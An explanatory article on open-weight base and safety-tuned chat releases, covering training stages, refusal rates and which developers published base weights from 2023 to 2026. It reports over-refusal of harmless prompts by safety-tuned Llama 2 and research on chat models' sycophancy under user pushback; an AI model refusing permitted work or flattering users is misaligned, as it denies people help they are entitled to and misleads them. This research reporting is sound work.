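# Releasing untuned base models alongside safety-tuned chat versions

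## What a base model is and how a chat version is made from it

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time, and its weights are the billions of numbers that determine which piece comes next. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as open weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Meta and several other open-weight developers have often published two sets of weights for one model. The base model has gone through pretraining only, so it continues text and has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful ones. The chat version, also called the instruct version, is the same model after further training to answer requests and refuse some of them. Publishing the two together is a paired release.

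People who work on open models and on AI safety disagree about releasing base models alongside chat versions. Supporters want base weights for research and for building other models. Critics object that a developer who trains a model to refuse requests, then also releases a version without that training, undoes much of its own work. Others think the argument hardly matters, because anyone with the chat weights can remove the refusals. Judging these positions requires knowing what each set of weights contains and how the chat version is made from the base model.

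### Pretraining

A developer begins with an enormous body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a run of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training program checks that output against the token that really did come next, then adjusts the weights so that the real one would have been a little more probable. In symbols, pretraining looks for weights $\theta$ that make this quantity small:

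$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigned to it given all the tokens before it. The formula has no term for truth, usefulness or harm. In learning to predict text well, a model picks up grammar, facts and programming languages, as well as slurs and common misconceptions.

A typical training run uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to slides from the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, which accompany Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Meta used 2 trillion tokens to train its 2023 model family, Llama 2, and the 70-billion-parameter model alone took about 1.7 million hours of processor time (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023).

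The same slides give an example of a base model's output. Given the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B writes "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush" and continues to John McCain, senator for Arizona. The output includes the right answer, but as part of the sort of list in which such a sentence might appear. A chat version treats the same words as a question, answers it and stops.

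A base model may continue a request instead of answering it. Fortune (2022) wrote that if a user asked GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well write more phrases like the request. Such a continuation is plausible because one exercise question often follows another on a web page.

### Post-training

Post-training covers everything a developer does to the model after pretraining. Llama 2 went through the classic sequence, starting with supervised fine-tuning. Annotators wrote prompts together with good answers, and the model was trained to reproduce the answers. Touvron and colleagues stopped at 27,540 examples because they found that a modest number of careful examples worked better than millions of mediocre ones.

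Preference training came next. Annotators compared replies to the same prompt and marked the better one. Meta used these choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores replies by how much people would like them. Reinforcement learning then used the scores in two ways. In rejection sampling, the chat model generates several replies and trains on the one with the highest score. Proximal policy optimisation adjusts the chat model's weights directly to make high-scoring replies more likely. Newer pipelines add reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer without human judgement.

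Safety tuning teaches the model to refuse, and Meta used it at every stage of tuning Llama 2. Annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out bad behaviour, along with safe replies to them. A separate reward model scored safety. Meta also had the model answer hostile prompts under an added instruction to be a responsible assistant, then trained it to give the same answers without the instruction. Teams of testers attacked successive versions, and Meta added their findings to the training data. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of successful attack prompts per tester per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45.

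A model therefore learns to follow instructions and to refuse some of them separately. In an example from the *Llama 2* paper, an early version trained on supervised examples wrote a scam email when asked, but a later version trained with safety reinforcement learning declined. In another experiment, Meta kept the helpfulness data at about 0.9 million samples and increased the safety data in steps from none to about 0.1 million. The most unsafe replies gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed level.

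Safety tuning also makes models refuse some harmless requests. With Llama 2, these false refusals were rare on ordinary prompts, about 0.05%, but much more common on a set of 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen because they sounded dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. The problem has persisted since Llama 2. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trace part of it to the stock refusal sentences in safety data, which make models more likely to judge a request by its surface wording.

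### What tuning changed in Llama 2

Meta ran the pretrained and chat models through the same two automatic tests. TruthfulQA uses questions that invite common misconceptions and measures the percentage of answers that are both truthful and informative. ToxiGen measures the percentage of outputs that a classifier judges toxic.

| Llama 2 size | TruthfulQA, pretrained | TruthfulQA, chat | ToxiGen, pretrained | ToxiGen, chat |
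|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 33.29 | 57.04 | 21.25 | 0.00 |
| 13B | 41.86 | 62.18 | 26.10 | 0.00 |
| 34B | 43.45 | 67.20 | 21.19 | 0.02 |
| 70B | 50.18 | 64.14 | 24.60 | 0.01 |

Roughly one in four of the 70B model's outputs was toxic before tuning, and one in ten thousand after. Its truthfulness score rose by 14 points. Size also improved truthfulness, since the largest pretrained model scored 17 points higher than the smallest, but it did not reduce toxicity. Some other developers' tuning reduced toxicity less. Falcon 7B, another open model of the period, went from 14.53% toxic outputs to 7.89% in its instruct version, and MPT 7B went from 22.32% to 16.33%.

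These figures are from July 2023 and describe old models. The two tests measure toxicity and accuracy, not whether a model can give useful help with a weapon or a cyberattack, so a ToxiGen score near zero is no evidence that the model has lost dangerous knowledge.

### Why a base model seldom refuses

Pretraining doesn't reward a model for refusing. A base model refuses when a refusal is the likely continuation of its text, and a refusal is an unlikely continuation of much of the text on the internet. But people do write "sorry, I can't help with that", and a prompt formatted as a conversation with an assistant makes such a line more likely.

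Some researchers were surprised by how often base models refuse harmful requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post, Connor Kissane and three co-authors gave 100 harmful requests to three small base models and counted replies that opened with a standard refusal phrase. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. An older base model, Pythia 12B, refused 13%. When the prompt also described a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused every time, which fits the idea that the model was continuing a scene. Many of the refusals by Pythia and LLaMA 1, another older model, were claims of ignorance or inability rather than objections to the request.

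Newer base models vary widely in how often they refuse harmful requests. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports refusal rates on 200 direct harmful requests of 97.5% for a Qwen base model, 47.5% for a LLaMA one and 29.5% for a Ministral one. Further tuning raised all three rates. Pretraining on raw text tends to produce a model that seldom refuses, but a particular model labeled "base" may refuse often. These rates come from plain requests, so they don't measure how well the models resist a determined misuser.

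A model that doesn't refuse may still fail to help. Kissane and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma 2 9B, given the conversation format of its chat version, mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense. A base model therefore differs from a helpful-only variant, which is a chat model that a developer has trained to comply with every request in order to measure what it can do without refusals. At least in the traditional pipeline, a base model hasn't been trained to answer requests, and its failures to answer look much like incompetence.

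They are a bad measure of its ability, though. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) gave the 7-billion-parameter base model Olmo 3 a set of mathematics problems and fixed only the first two tokens of each reply. Its score rose from 42% to 78%, with no change to the weights. A version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. For that model, much of what the extra training appeared to teach was already in the base model, and training mainly made it more likely to appear. But the same search found no effective opening for Llama 3.1 8B, and longer post-training pipelines may well add new abilities.

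### Three layers of protection

What stands between a model and a misuser can sit in three different places, and a downloader doesn't receive all of them.

A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of a base model by removing documents that contain it before pretraining, which is known as pretraining data filtering. The chat version is made from the base model, so it also lacks that knowledge unless later training adds it. For Llama 2, Meta excluded only certain sites with a lot of personal information, because it expected an unfiltered model to be better at tasks such as detecting hate speech and to need fewer examples during safety tuning. The *Llama 2* paper therefore tells users to deploy the models only after significant safety tuning.

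Safety tuning trains refusals into the chat version's weights, so every copy of that version includes them. Someone who downloads the base model gets none of this training, only whatever tendency to refuse the model learned from its pretraining text.

Service-level safeguards are the filters and monitoring that a provider runs around a hosted model. A provider can screen prompts and replies, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. These safeguards run on the provider's machines, so neither the base nor the chat download includes them. Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model, in August 2026. In its model card, which the software company Unsloth reproduces, Meta strongly recommends that deployers run the model inside a larger system with additional guardrails of their own. An honest business may do so, but someone running the model at home to misuse it has no reason to.

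In a paired release, only the chat model has been trained to refuse some requests. Both models share the same pretraining data, so anything left out of it is missing for both, and neither download includes the provider's filters.

### Why "base" is a less clean category than it was

That account assumes a sharp line between pretraining on found text and post-training on conversations. Developers have been blurring that line for years, and the high refusal rates above are one result.

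Some of the blurring between base and chat models comes from the pretraining data. Readers of *Base LLMs refuse too* pointed out that Alibaba's report on Qwen2 describes pretraining data written by earlier Qwen models, with instruction examples mixed in. Web text collected since late 2022 also contains ChatGPT's replies, including refusals. This contamination can't fully explain why base models refuse, since LLaMA 1 was trained on text that predates ChatGPT and still refused about half the requests it was given.

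A developer can also deliberately put safety behaviour into pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes models pretrained with regular passages of safety reflection. Before any fine-tuning, one set of attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time on an ordinary base model, 2.92% on one pretrained this way, and 1.01% on a variant.

Mid-training comes between pretraining and post-training, and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a distinct part of model development. It usually keeps the next-token objective but changes the training data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and says that the data often includes code, mathematics and text in instruction format. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a mid-training stage of about 1.9 trillion tokens, almost as many as Meta used for all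 of Llama 2's pretraining. This stage included examples of agents at work, so the model saw them before post-training.

Mid-training can give a base model specific habits, so its output differs from a plain sample of internet text. Olmo 3's mid-training data contains worked reasoning written by other models, and 83% of those passages open with the word "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced that word with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the data and retrained the model. When its replies were made to begin with "Chicken", the model solved 37.2% of the mathematics problems, compared with 2.4% without the edit to the data.

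This drift can extend to pretraining itself, as Muse Glimmer shows. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced it on August 10 as a 30-billion-parameter model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. According to Meta's description, carried by IT-Online, its pretraining used logit distillation from a much larger Meta model, Muse Spark. In logit distillation, the smaller model learns to match the scores that the larger one gives to candidate next tokens. Muse Glimmer could therefore pick up any habits of refusal or assistance in those scores before its own post-training began. Mid-training then supplied reasoning traces, and post-training added supervised examples and reinforcement learning, both with safety components.

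Meta's *Muse Glimmer* collection page labels the full-precision weights "Base model", apparently because the compressed files are derived from them. Anyone who downloads these weights expecting a model without safety tuning will get a chat version instead. The model card lists no separate checkpoint from before post-training.

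## Which developers have published base weights, 2023 to 2026

Meta began its Llama series in 2023 by publishing a base model with no chat version. After that it usually published both, but it released its two open-weight Muse models in 2026 only as chat versions. DeepSeek still publishes base weights for its largest models, Alibaba publishes them for its smaller ones, and OpenAI has published no base language model since GPT-2 in 2019.

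### Meta's Llama models

Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (7B to 65B), which are the numbers that make up a model's weights. Researchers had to apply for access, and the licence prohibited commercial use. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights on the message board 4chan, so people could get them without Meta's approval.

Meta had also trained a version of the 65B model to follow instructions, called LLaMA-I. The LLaMA paper gives its test results, but Meta published only the base weights. Others soon made their own tuned versions. In March 2023 a Stanford group made Alpaca by training the 7B model on 52,000 instruction examples, for less than $600.

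In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, its first model published in both base and chat versions. Anyone who accepted the licence could download either version and use it commercially, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. In May 2023 MosaicML, an American start-up, had already released its MPT-7B base model with instruct and chat versions, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had done much the same with Falcon.

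Meta released Llama 2 without its 34B model. Touvron and colleagues reported results for the model but delayed its release because they had not had time to test it enough with hostile prompts. Meta held back both the base and chat versions, although the testing described in the paper was mostly of chat models. In August 2023, Meta released Code Llama, a family built on Llama 2 and trained further on code, which included a 34B model in base and instruct forms.

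Meta then published both base and chat weights for Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2. The largest model was Llama 3.1 405B, whose base weights were among the most capable that anyone could download in July 2024. The same licence covered both versions of each model, so users of either accepted the same list of forbidden uses.

Unlike earlier Llama releases, Llama 3.3 came without a new base model. Meta published only a 70B instruct model in December 2024 and didn't explain why. It had probably post-trained an existing base model again, since the model cards for Llama 3.3 and Llama 3.1 70B list the same amount of pretraining data and the same cut-off date. If so, the base was already public.

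Meta resumed paired releases in April 2025 with Llama 4, publishing base and chat versions of two models, Scout and Maverick. Both are mixture-of-experts models that use 17B parameters for each token, out of 109B in Scout and about 400B in Maverick. Meta also previewed a much larger model, Behemoth, but did not publish base or chat weights for it.

| Meta model | Date | Total parameters | Weights published | Licence |
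|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Feb 2023 | 7B to 65B | Base only, for approved researchers | Non-commercial research licence |
| Llama 2 | Jul 2023 | 7B, 13B, 70B | Both | Llama 2 Community License |
| Llama 3 | Apr 2024 | 8B, 70B | Both | Llama 3 Community License |
| Llama 3.1 | Jul 2024 | 8B, 70B, 405B | Both | Llama 3.1 Community License |
| Llama 3.2 | Sep 2024 | 1B, 3B, 11B, 90B | Both | Llama 3.2 Community License |
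| Llama 3.3 | Dec 2024 | 70B | Chat only | Llama 3.3 Community License |
| Llama 4 | Apr 2025 | 109B, 400B | Both | Llama 4 Community License |
| Code World Model | Sep 2025 | 32B | Both | Non-commercial research licence |
| Muse Spark | Apr 2026 | Not disclosed at launch | Neither | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | Aug 2026 | 30B | Chat only | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark Open | Oct 2026 | 816B | Chat only; no base announced | Muse Model License |

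### From Llama to Muse

Meta did not release the weights of its next flagship, Muse Spark, the first product of its Superintelligence Labs. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* described it as the company's first AI model without open weights. Users could access it through Meta's website and app, and selected developers through a private preview.

Four months later Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), the launch came more than a year after the company's last open model, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in an essay published that day that another would follow soon. That count leaves out Meta's research releases. In September 2025 its research group FAIR had published Code World Model, a 32B model for studying code, with separate checkpoints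 from before and after post-training. (A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training.)

Muse Glimmer had a base model. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta's technical report from October 2026, describes how the team made it. They trained the model by logit distillation from Muse Spark for the first 95% of pretraining, using only the 256 highest-scoring tokens at each step, and switched to ordinary next-token prediction for the last 5%. They then averaged four late checkpoints and put the result through two phases of mid-training. The first added reasoning traces and worked solutions. The second added examples of agents using tools and extended the context window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Post-training started from what the team calls "the base checkpoint".

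Meta therefore had at least three checkpoints it could have published as a base model: one from the end of pretraining and one from the end of each mid-training phase. They would have suited different users. The earliest is closest to a plain text predictor, although it was trained mostly on another model's scores. The latest had already been trained on many demonstrations of the work Glimmer was meant to do.

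*Muse Glimmer 30B* lists no base weights among the released files, only the full-precision weights, compressed weights and a small companion network that speeds up generation. The model card that Unsloth reproduces adds the image encoder and describes the full-precision weights as intended "for fine-tuning and research". People have long wanted base weights for both purposes, but here Meta offers the finished agent as the starting point.

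According to *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's download page for the compressed files, the full-precision weights that Meta labels "Base model" come with the same chat template as the compressed files. This template makes the model reason before every answer, with no way to turn the reasoning off.

Meta released Muse Spark Open on October 15, 2026. The model has 816B parameters and uses 42B for each token. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) announced one set of weights, under a new licence with limited commercial terms that let many developers use the model for free. The announcement does not mention a base checkpoint. It describes "additional safety post-training", which Meta added because open weights carry their own risks.

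The team behind PyTorch, Meta's widely used machine-learning software, writes in *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) that the extra training makes the model more robust against misuse when it runs without a provider's guardrails. The post also says that Muse Spark Open shares its base model with Muse Spark 1.3, a newer model on Meta's developer site, so publishing that base would also have given outsiders the foundation of the newer model.

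Both announcements invite developers to train Muse Spark Open further, and Meta has adapted its training software for this. However, they have to start from weights that already contain Meta's safety tuning. With Llama 4, developers could start from either the base or the safety-tuned version.

### Whether Meta has stopped

Meta has stopped publishing base weights in its main product line, at least for now. Llama 4, released twenty months ago, was the last model in that line to come with both base and chat versions, and neither of the two open models since then included a base. Meta has not announced a policy against publishing base weights, and neither the release announcements nor the main text of the Glimmer report explains why they are missing.

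The closest thing to a reason for withholding base weights is a remark about a different decision. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, relays a Bloomberg report that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Wang was talking about Muse Wonder, a stronger model that Meta has kept closed altogether, so his remark doesn't explain why Meta would publish a model's chat weights but not its base weights.

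Meta may have withheld the base version of Muse Spark Open for safety reasons. It trained the released model to behave safely without outside guardrails, and the base model would have had none of that training. Safety is a weaker explanation for withholding Muse Glimmer's base version, because Meta judged Glimmer to be about as capable as other open models its size, including Gemma 4 31B, whose base version Google has published.

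Meta may have withheld both base models out of commercial caution. Muse Glimmer was trained on Muse Spark's token scores, and Muse Spark Open has the same base as a newer Muse Spark, so a competitor might learn more about Meta's closed models from the base weights than from the chat versions. This is a guess based on the timing and on how the models are related. Meta may instead have seen too little demand to justify testing and supporting another download.

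Two releases are a small sample. Meta released Llama 3.3 without a base model, then resumed publishing base models four months later. This time, however, the missing base models are new, and Meta has never published them under another name.

Meta's older base weights are still available. Its developer site lists Llama 3 and Llama 4 beside the Muse models, and Meta could not recall the copies people have already downloaded even if it took those pages down.

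### Other developers

The next table lists the main releases from developers other than Meta, including several that published a base model with no chat version. In the table, "chat" means any post-trained version, including reasoning models. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences allow commercial use and modification with few conditions.

| Developer | Model | Date | Weights published | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
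| MosaicML | MPT-7B | May 2023 | Both | Apache 2.0 for the base; chat version non-commercial |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon 7B, 40B | May 2023 | Both | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B | Sep 2023 | Both | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 (123B) | Jul 2024 | Chat only | Mistral Research License |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 3 (24B) | Jan 2025 | Both | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 (675B) | Dec 2025 | Both | Apache 2.0 |
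| Microsoft | Phi-2 (2.7B) | Dec 2023 | Base only | Research licence, later MIT |
| Microsoft | Phi-3 (3.8B to 14B) | Apr–May 2024 | Chat only | MIT |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 (14B) | Dec 2024 | Chat only | Research licence, later MIT |
| Google | Gemma (2B, 7B) | Feb 2024 | Both | Gemma Terms of Use |
| Google | Gemma 2 (2B to 27B) | Jun–Jul 2024 | Both | Gemma Terms of Use |
| Google | Gemma 3 (1B to 27B) | Mar 2025 | Both | Gemma Terms of Use |
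| Google | Gemma 4 (up to 31B) | Apr 2026 | Both | Apache 2.0 |
| Ai2 | OLMo 2 (7B, 13B) | Nov 2024 | Both | Apache 2.0 |
| Ai2 | Olmo 3 (7B, 32B) | Nov 2025 | Both, with intermediate checkpoints | Apache 2.0 |
| xAI | Grok-1 (314B) | Mar 2024 | Base only | Apache 2.0 |
| xAI | Grok 2 | Aug 2025 | Chat only | Grok 2 Community License |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5 (0.5B to 72B) | Sep 2024 | Both, at every size | Apache 2.0 for most sizes |
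| Alibaba | Qwen3 (0.6B to 235B) | Apr 2025 | Both for six models; chat only for the 32B and 235B | Apache 2.0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5 (up to 397B) | Feb–Mar 2026 | Both for several smaller models; chat only for the 397B | Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek LLM (7B, 67B) | Nov 2023 | Both | DeepSeek Model License |
| DeepSeek | V3 (671B) | Dec 2024 | Both | DeepSeek Model License |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 (671B) | Aug 2025 | Both | MIT |
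| DeepSeek | V4 (284B, 1.6T) | Apr 2026 | Both | MIT |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 (1T) | Jul 2025 | Both | Modified MIT |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (1T) | Jan 2026 | Chat only | Modified MIT |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.5 (106B, 355B) | Jul 2025 | Both | MIT |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.6 (355B) | Sep 2025 | Chat only | MIT |
| Zhipu | GLM-5 (744B) | Feb 2026 | Chat only | MIT |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss (20B, 120B) | Aug 2025 | Chat only | Apache 2.0 |
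| Arcee | Trinity Large (400B) | Jan 2026 | Both, with an earlier checkpoint | Apache 2.0 |

Google has been the most consistent of the large companies in publishing base weights. Each main Gemma generation has come in pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, and Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 instead of its own terms of use. These models are small compared with Google's closed Gemini line, so the company has never had to decide publicly whether to release a flagship model's base weights.

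Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes the most. It released the training data and code for Olmo 3, along with checkpoints from successive stages of training, so researchers can compare the model before and after mid-training. Arcee, a small American company, published less for Trinity Large, but it did release a checkpoint called TrueBase alongside the usual base. TrueBase was taken before the training data included any instruction examples.

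DeepSeek has published base weights for each of its main generations, and its pairs of base and chat models have grown from 67 billion parameters to 1.6 trillion. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that a new company framework bars DeepSeek from publishing the weights of models in the highest of three capability tiers unless it can document a sufficient margin of safety.

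Microsoft and xAI both switched from releasing only base models to releasing only tuned ones. Microsoft released Phi-2 only as a base model and presented its lack of preference training as useful to safety researchers. Four months later, it published only instruct versions of Phi-3. xAI described Grok-1 as a raw checkpoint from the end of pretraining, not tuned for dialogue or any other use. Its later release, Grok 2, was already post-trained.

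OpenAI's gpt-oss models were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, a pure text predictor. Both gpt-oss models had been through post-training, and OpenAI has not published their base weights.

### How size and date matter

Alibaba is the clearest case of a developer publishing base weights for its smaller models but not its largest. Qwen2.5 had a base version at every size from 0.5B to 72B. With Qwen3, it published base weights for five dense models up to 14B and for a 30B mixture-of-experts model, but not for the dense 32B or the 235B flagship.

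Post-training explains better than size alone why the 30B model has a public base and the 32B doesn't. Alibaba put the 32B and 235B models through its full post-training pipeline, then used them as teachers for the six smaller ones, a method that *Muse Glimmer 30B* calls strong-to-weak distillation and compares with its own. Those two teachers are the only models without public base weights. Alibaba's announcement gave no reason for the omission, but the company seems more likely to have been protecting its best models than applying a limit on size.

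Across developers, a model's size does little to predict whether its base weights are published. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral have published base models of more than 600B parameters, while Microsoft withheld the base of a 3.8B model that could run on a phone. OpenAI and Meta also withheld the bases of 20B and 30B models, respectively.

Developers often publish a base model with the first release of a generation and then issue chat-only updates. Llama 3.3 was one such update. Another was Mistral Small 3.2, released in June 2025, which updated a model whose base Mistral had published that March. In such cases the developer may not be withholding anything, since the pretrained model underneath is already public.

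Some developers have done new pretraining for an update without publishing the resulting base model. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by continuing to pretrain the public Kimi K2 base on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, but published only the finished model. Zhipu pretrained GLM-5 as a new, much larger model and released only the post-trained version. Neither company explained the choice in its release announcement.

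The base-only releases in the two tables, LLaMA, Phi-2 and Grok-1, all appeared between February 2023 and March 2024. Paired releases were the norm through 2024, with Phi-3 and Mistral Large 2 as the main exceptions. Since the middle of 2025, chat-only releases have become much more common among leading developers, including OpenAI, Zhipu, Moonshot and Meta. But DeepSeek V4 and Gemma 4 both came with base weights in April 2026.

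Licences, by contrast, have become more permissive, and several developers that began with custom terms now use Apache 2.0 or MIT. But some of the most permissively licensed models, such as gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer, have no public base model. A permissive licence lets people do almost anything with the released files, but it doesn't oblige the developer to publish earlier checkpoints.

Two recent releases will help show whether these habits last. Kitson reports that Mistral has released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model whose predecessor came with a base version. On December 4, 2026, TechNode listed Alibaba's release of Qwen4-35B-A3B, which is close in size to the largest Qwen3 model with public base weights. Both notices are brief, and neither mentions a base version.

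## The case for publishing base weights

Many arguments for publishing base weights are arguments for open weights in general. Zuckerberg, in *The Future is for Everyone*, argues that powerful AI will do more good if everyone can direct it than if a few institutions control it. Thinking Machines, which has released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, makes a more cautious case in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, arguing that open models keep expertise from concentrating in a few laboratories and let outsiders inspect and revise their makers' choices. Meta's *Llama 2* paper adds that open release lets small businesses build products on models they could not afford to develop.

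Chat weights are enough for someone who wants to run a model privately, look inside it or avoid depending on a supplier. Supporters of publishing base weights therefore point to two things that chat weights lack. A base model is a starting point without another company's decisions about how an assistant should behave, and it is evidence of what the model was like before those decisions. The European Open Source AI Index scores base weights and end-user weights separately.

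### Customisation

The fullest statement of the customisation argument is the Llama 3 edition of Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024). The guide describes Meta's models as part of a larger system that "puts the developer in the driver seat". The company building a product chooses how the model will be used, writes a content policy for its audience and trains the model to follow that policy.

Meta doubts that anyone could tune a model for safety in a way that suits everybody, because a model that blocks more bad requests will also block more good ones. Its example is the question "How does a ponzi scheme operate?" A model with a strict policy against scams refuses to answer, while a more helpful one explains in full. A bank that trains fraud investigators and a company that makes a homework app for children could reasonably choose different policies.

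In return for this freedom, Meta makes developers responsible for assessing the risks of their own use. It advises anyone who starts from the pretrained model to tune it and to add Llama Guard 2, a separate model that screens prompts and replies.

Meta's choices about pretraining data follow the same division of labour. It filtered Llama 2's data only lightly, partly to make later safety tuning easier. It also worried that heavy scrubbing would accidentally remove some demographic groups from the data. About 0.2% of documents in a sample of the English text scored 0.5 or higher on a toxicity classifier, and Meta left such documents in. According to the later guide, a model that has seen too little unsafe content may not recognise it, which could make tuning less effective.

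These reasons all assume that somebody will do the safety tuning, which is why Meta warned in *Llama 2* against deploying the models without it and told users of the base versions to be particularly careful. This arrangement suits a company with customers and a legal department, but it gives Meta no control over a downloader who never meant to tune for safety.

Other developers make the argument more briefly. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* announcement page recommends the base model to people who want "full control for fine-tuning and custom solutions" and the instruct version for general chat and agent work. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* model card offers weights "without any pre-baked alignment".

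Research on sycophancy, the habit of giving way to a user who pushes back, gives some idea of how much of its tuning a chat version passes on to models built from it. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tests how well earlier checkpoints predict which questions each model gives way on under pressure. The best predictor was the model's own checkpoint after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model, and the worst was the base. Models with the same base but different post-training gave way on different questions. The exceptions were five Olmo 3 models that Ai2 had trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base, without supervised examples. For those, the base accounted for 33% to 94% of the variation left after allowing for its answers without pressure.

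Most of a typical chat model's weaknesses therefore seem to come from its developer's post-training, and a company that builds on the chat version inherits them. The company's own training might remove them, but the study did not test this.

But anyone who starts from a published base model also inherits the developer's last pretraining choices, and ordinary tests may not reveal them. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly pretrained model and gave each one different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, at most 1% of what the model had already been trained on. After the same supervised fine-tuning, all six scored within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusal and capability. Yet identical further training then produced very different results across the six models.

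### A Japanese model built from base and chat weights

The Swallow project adapts foreign open models to Japanese. The Institute of Science Tokyo runs it with AIST, Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. The team started from base weights for some models and from chat weights when it had no alternative, so its results come close to testing the customisation argument.

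Developers adapt base models to new languages mainly through continued pretraining, which is further next-token training on text that the original developer used little of. According to Swallow LLM, this raised the average score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Japanese tasks from 0.4359 to 0.4905.

OpenAI published no base model for gpt-oss, so the team had to continue pretraining from the finished reasoning model. According to slides from AIST, plain continued pretraining turns a reasoning model back into a non-reasoning one, with a large loss of performance. The new training damages the post-training that makes the chat version valuable.

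Swallow LLM's *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026) describes the remedy. The team used gpt-oss to generate chat replies and worked reasoning, mixed them into a corpus of 400 billion tokens, and then did its own supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The 20B model gained 13.0 points on a test of knowledge about Japan and 23.3 points on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition. The 120B model also improved on both but lost 8.6 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions in English, and the team has not yet found the cause.

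The team could still do the work without the base model, but it was more delicate. Some of the extra effort would have been needed anyway, since the team used the same kind of mixture on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, including two that it started from the base. Swallow LLM's *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026) reports the results. The baseline in the last column is Alibaba's own model of the same size.

| Swallow model | Starting point | Japanese average | English average | English against baseline |
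|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Swallow 8B | Base | 0.557 | 0.694 | No better |
| Qwen3 Swallow 30B-A3B | Base | 0.591 | 0.732 | Lower |
| Qwen3 Swallow 32B | Chat version | 0.609 | 0.792 | Higher on many tasks |

The model that the team built on chat weights performed best in both languages. The comparison is imperfect because the 32B model uses all its parameters for every token, while the 30B uses only about a tenth of them. Alibaba had also given the 32B its full post-training pipeline. Still, the result is some evidence against the claim that serious customisation needs a base model. Building on another developer's tuning can be worthwhile, especially when it includes expensive training in reasoning.

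Continued pretraining seems to affect which language a model reasons in. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a model without continued pretraining in Japanese still reasoned in English after about 15,000 steps of reinforcement learning, unless a task asked for Japanese. A model based on Swallow, which had that pretraining, switched entirely to Japanese within a few hundred steps. The study concludes that the switch required both the Japanese pretraining and a reward for using Japanese. Such pretraining is simpler with a base model, which has fewer post-training behaviors to preserve.

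### What researchers use base models for

With chat weights alone, researchers see the combined effect of pretraining and post-training. A base model lets them separate the two.

The best-known dispute of this kind is over whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or makes it use abilities it already has. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no supervised examples in between. The resulting model could reason at length about mathematics, but nobody can tell which of the two had happened by looking only at the finished model.

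Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them succeed, the usual estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

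The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n all fail. At k = 1, the measure is ordinary accuracy. At large k, it shows whether the model can produce a correct solution at all.

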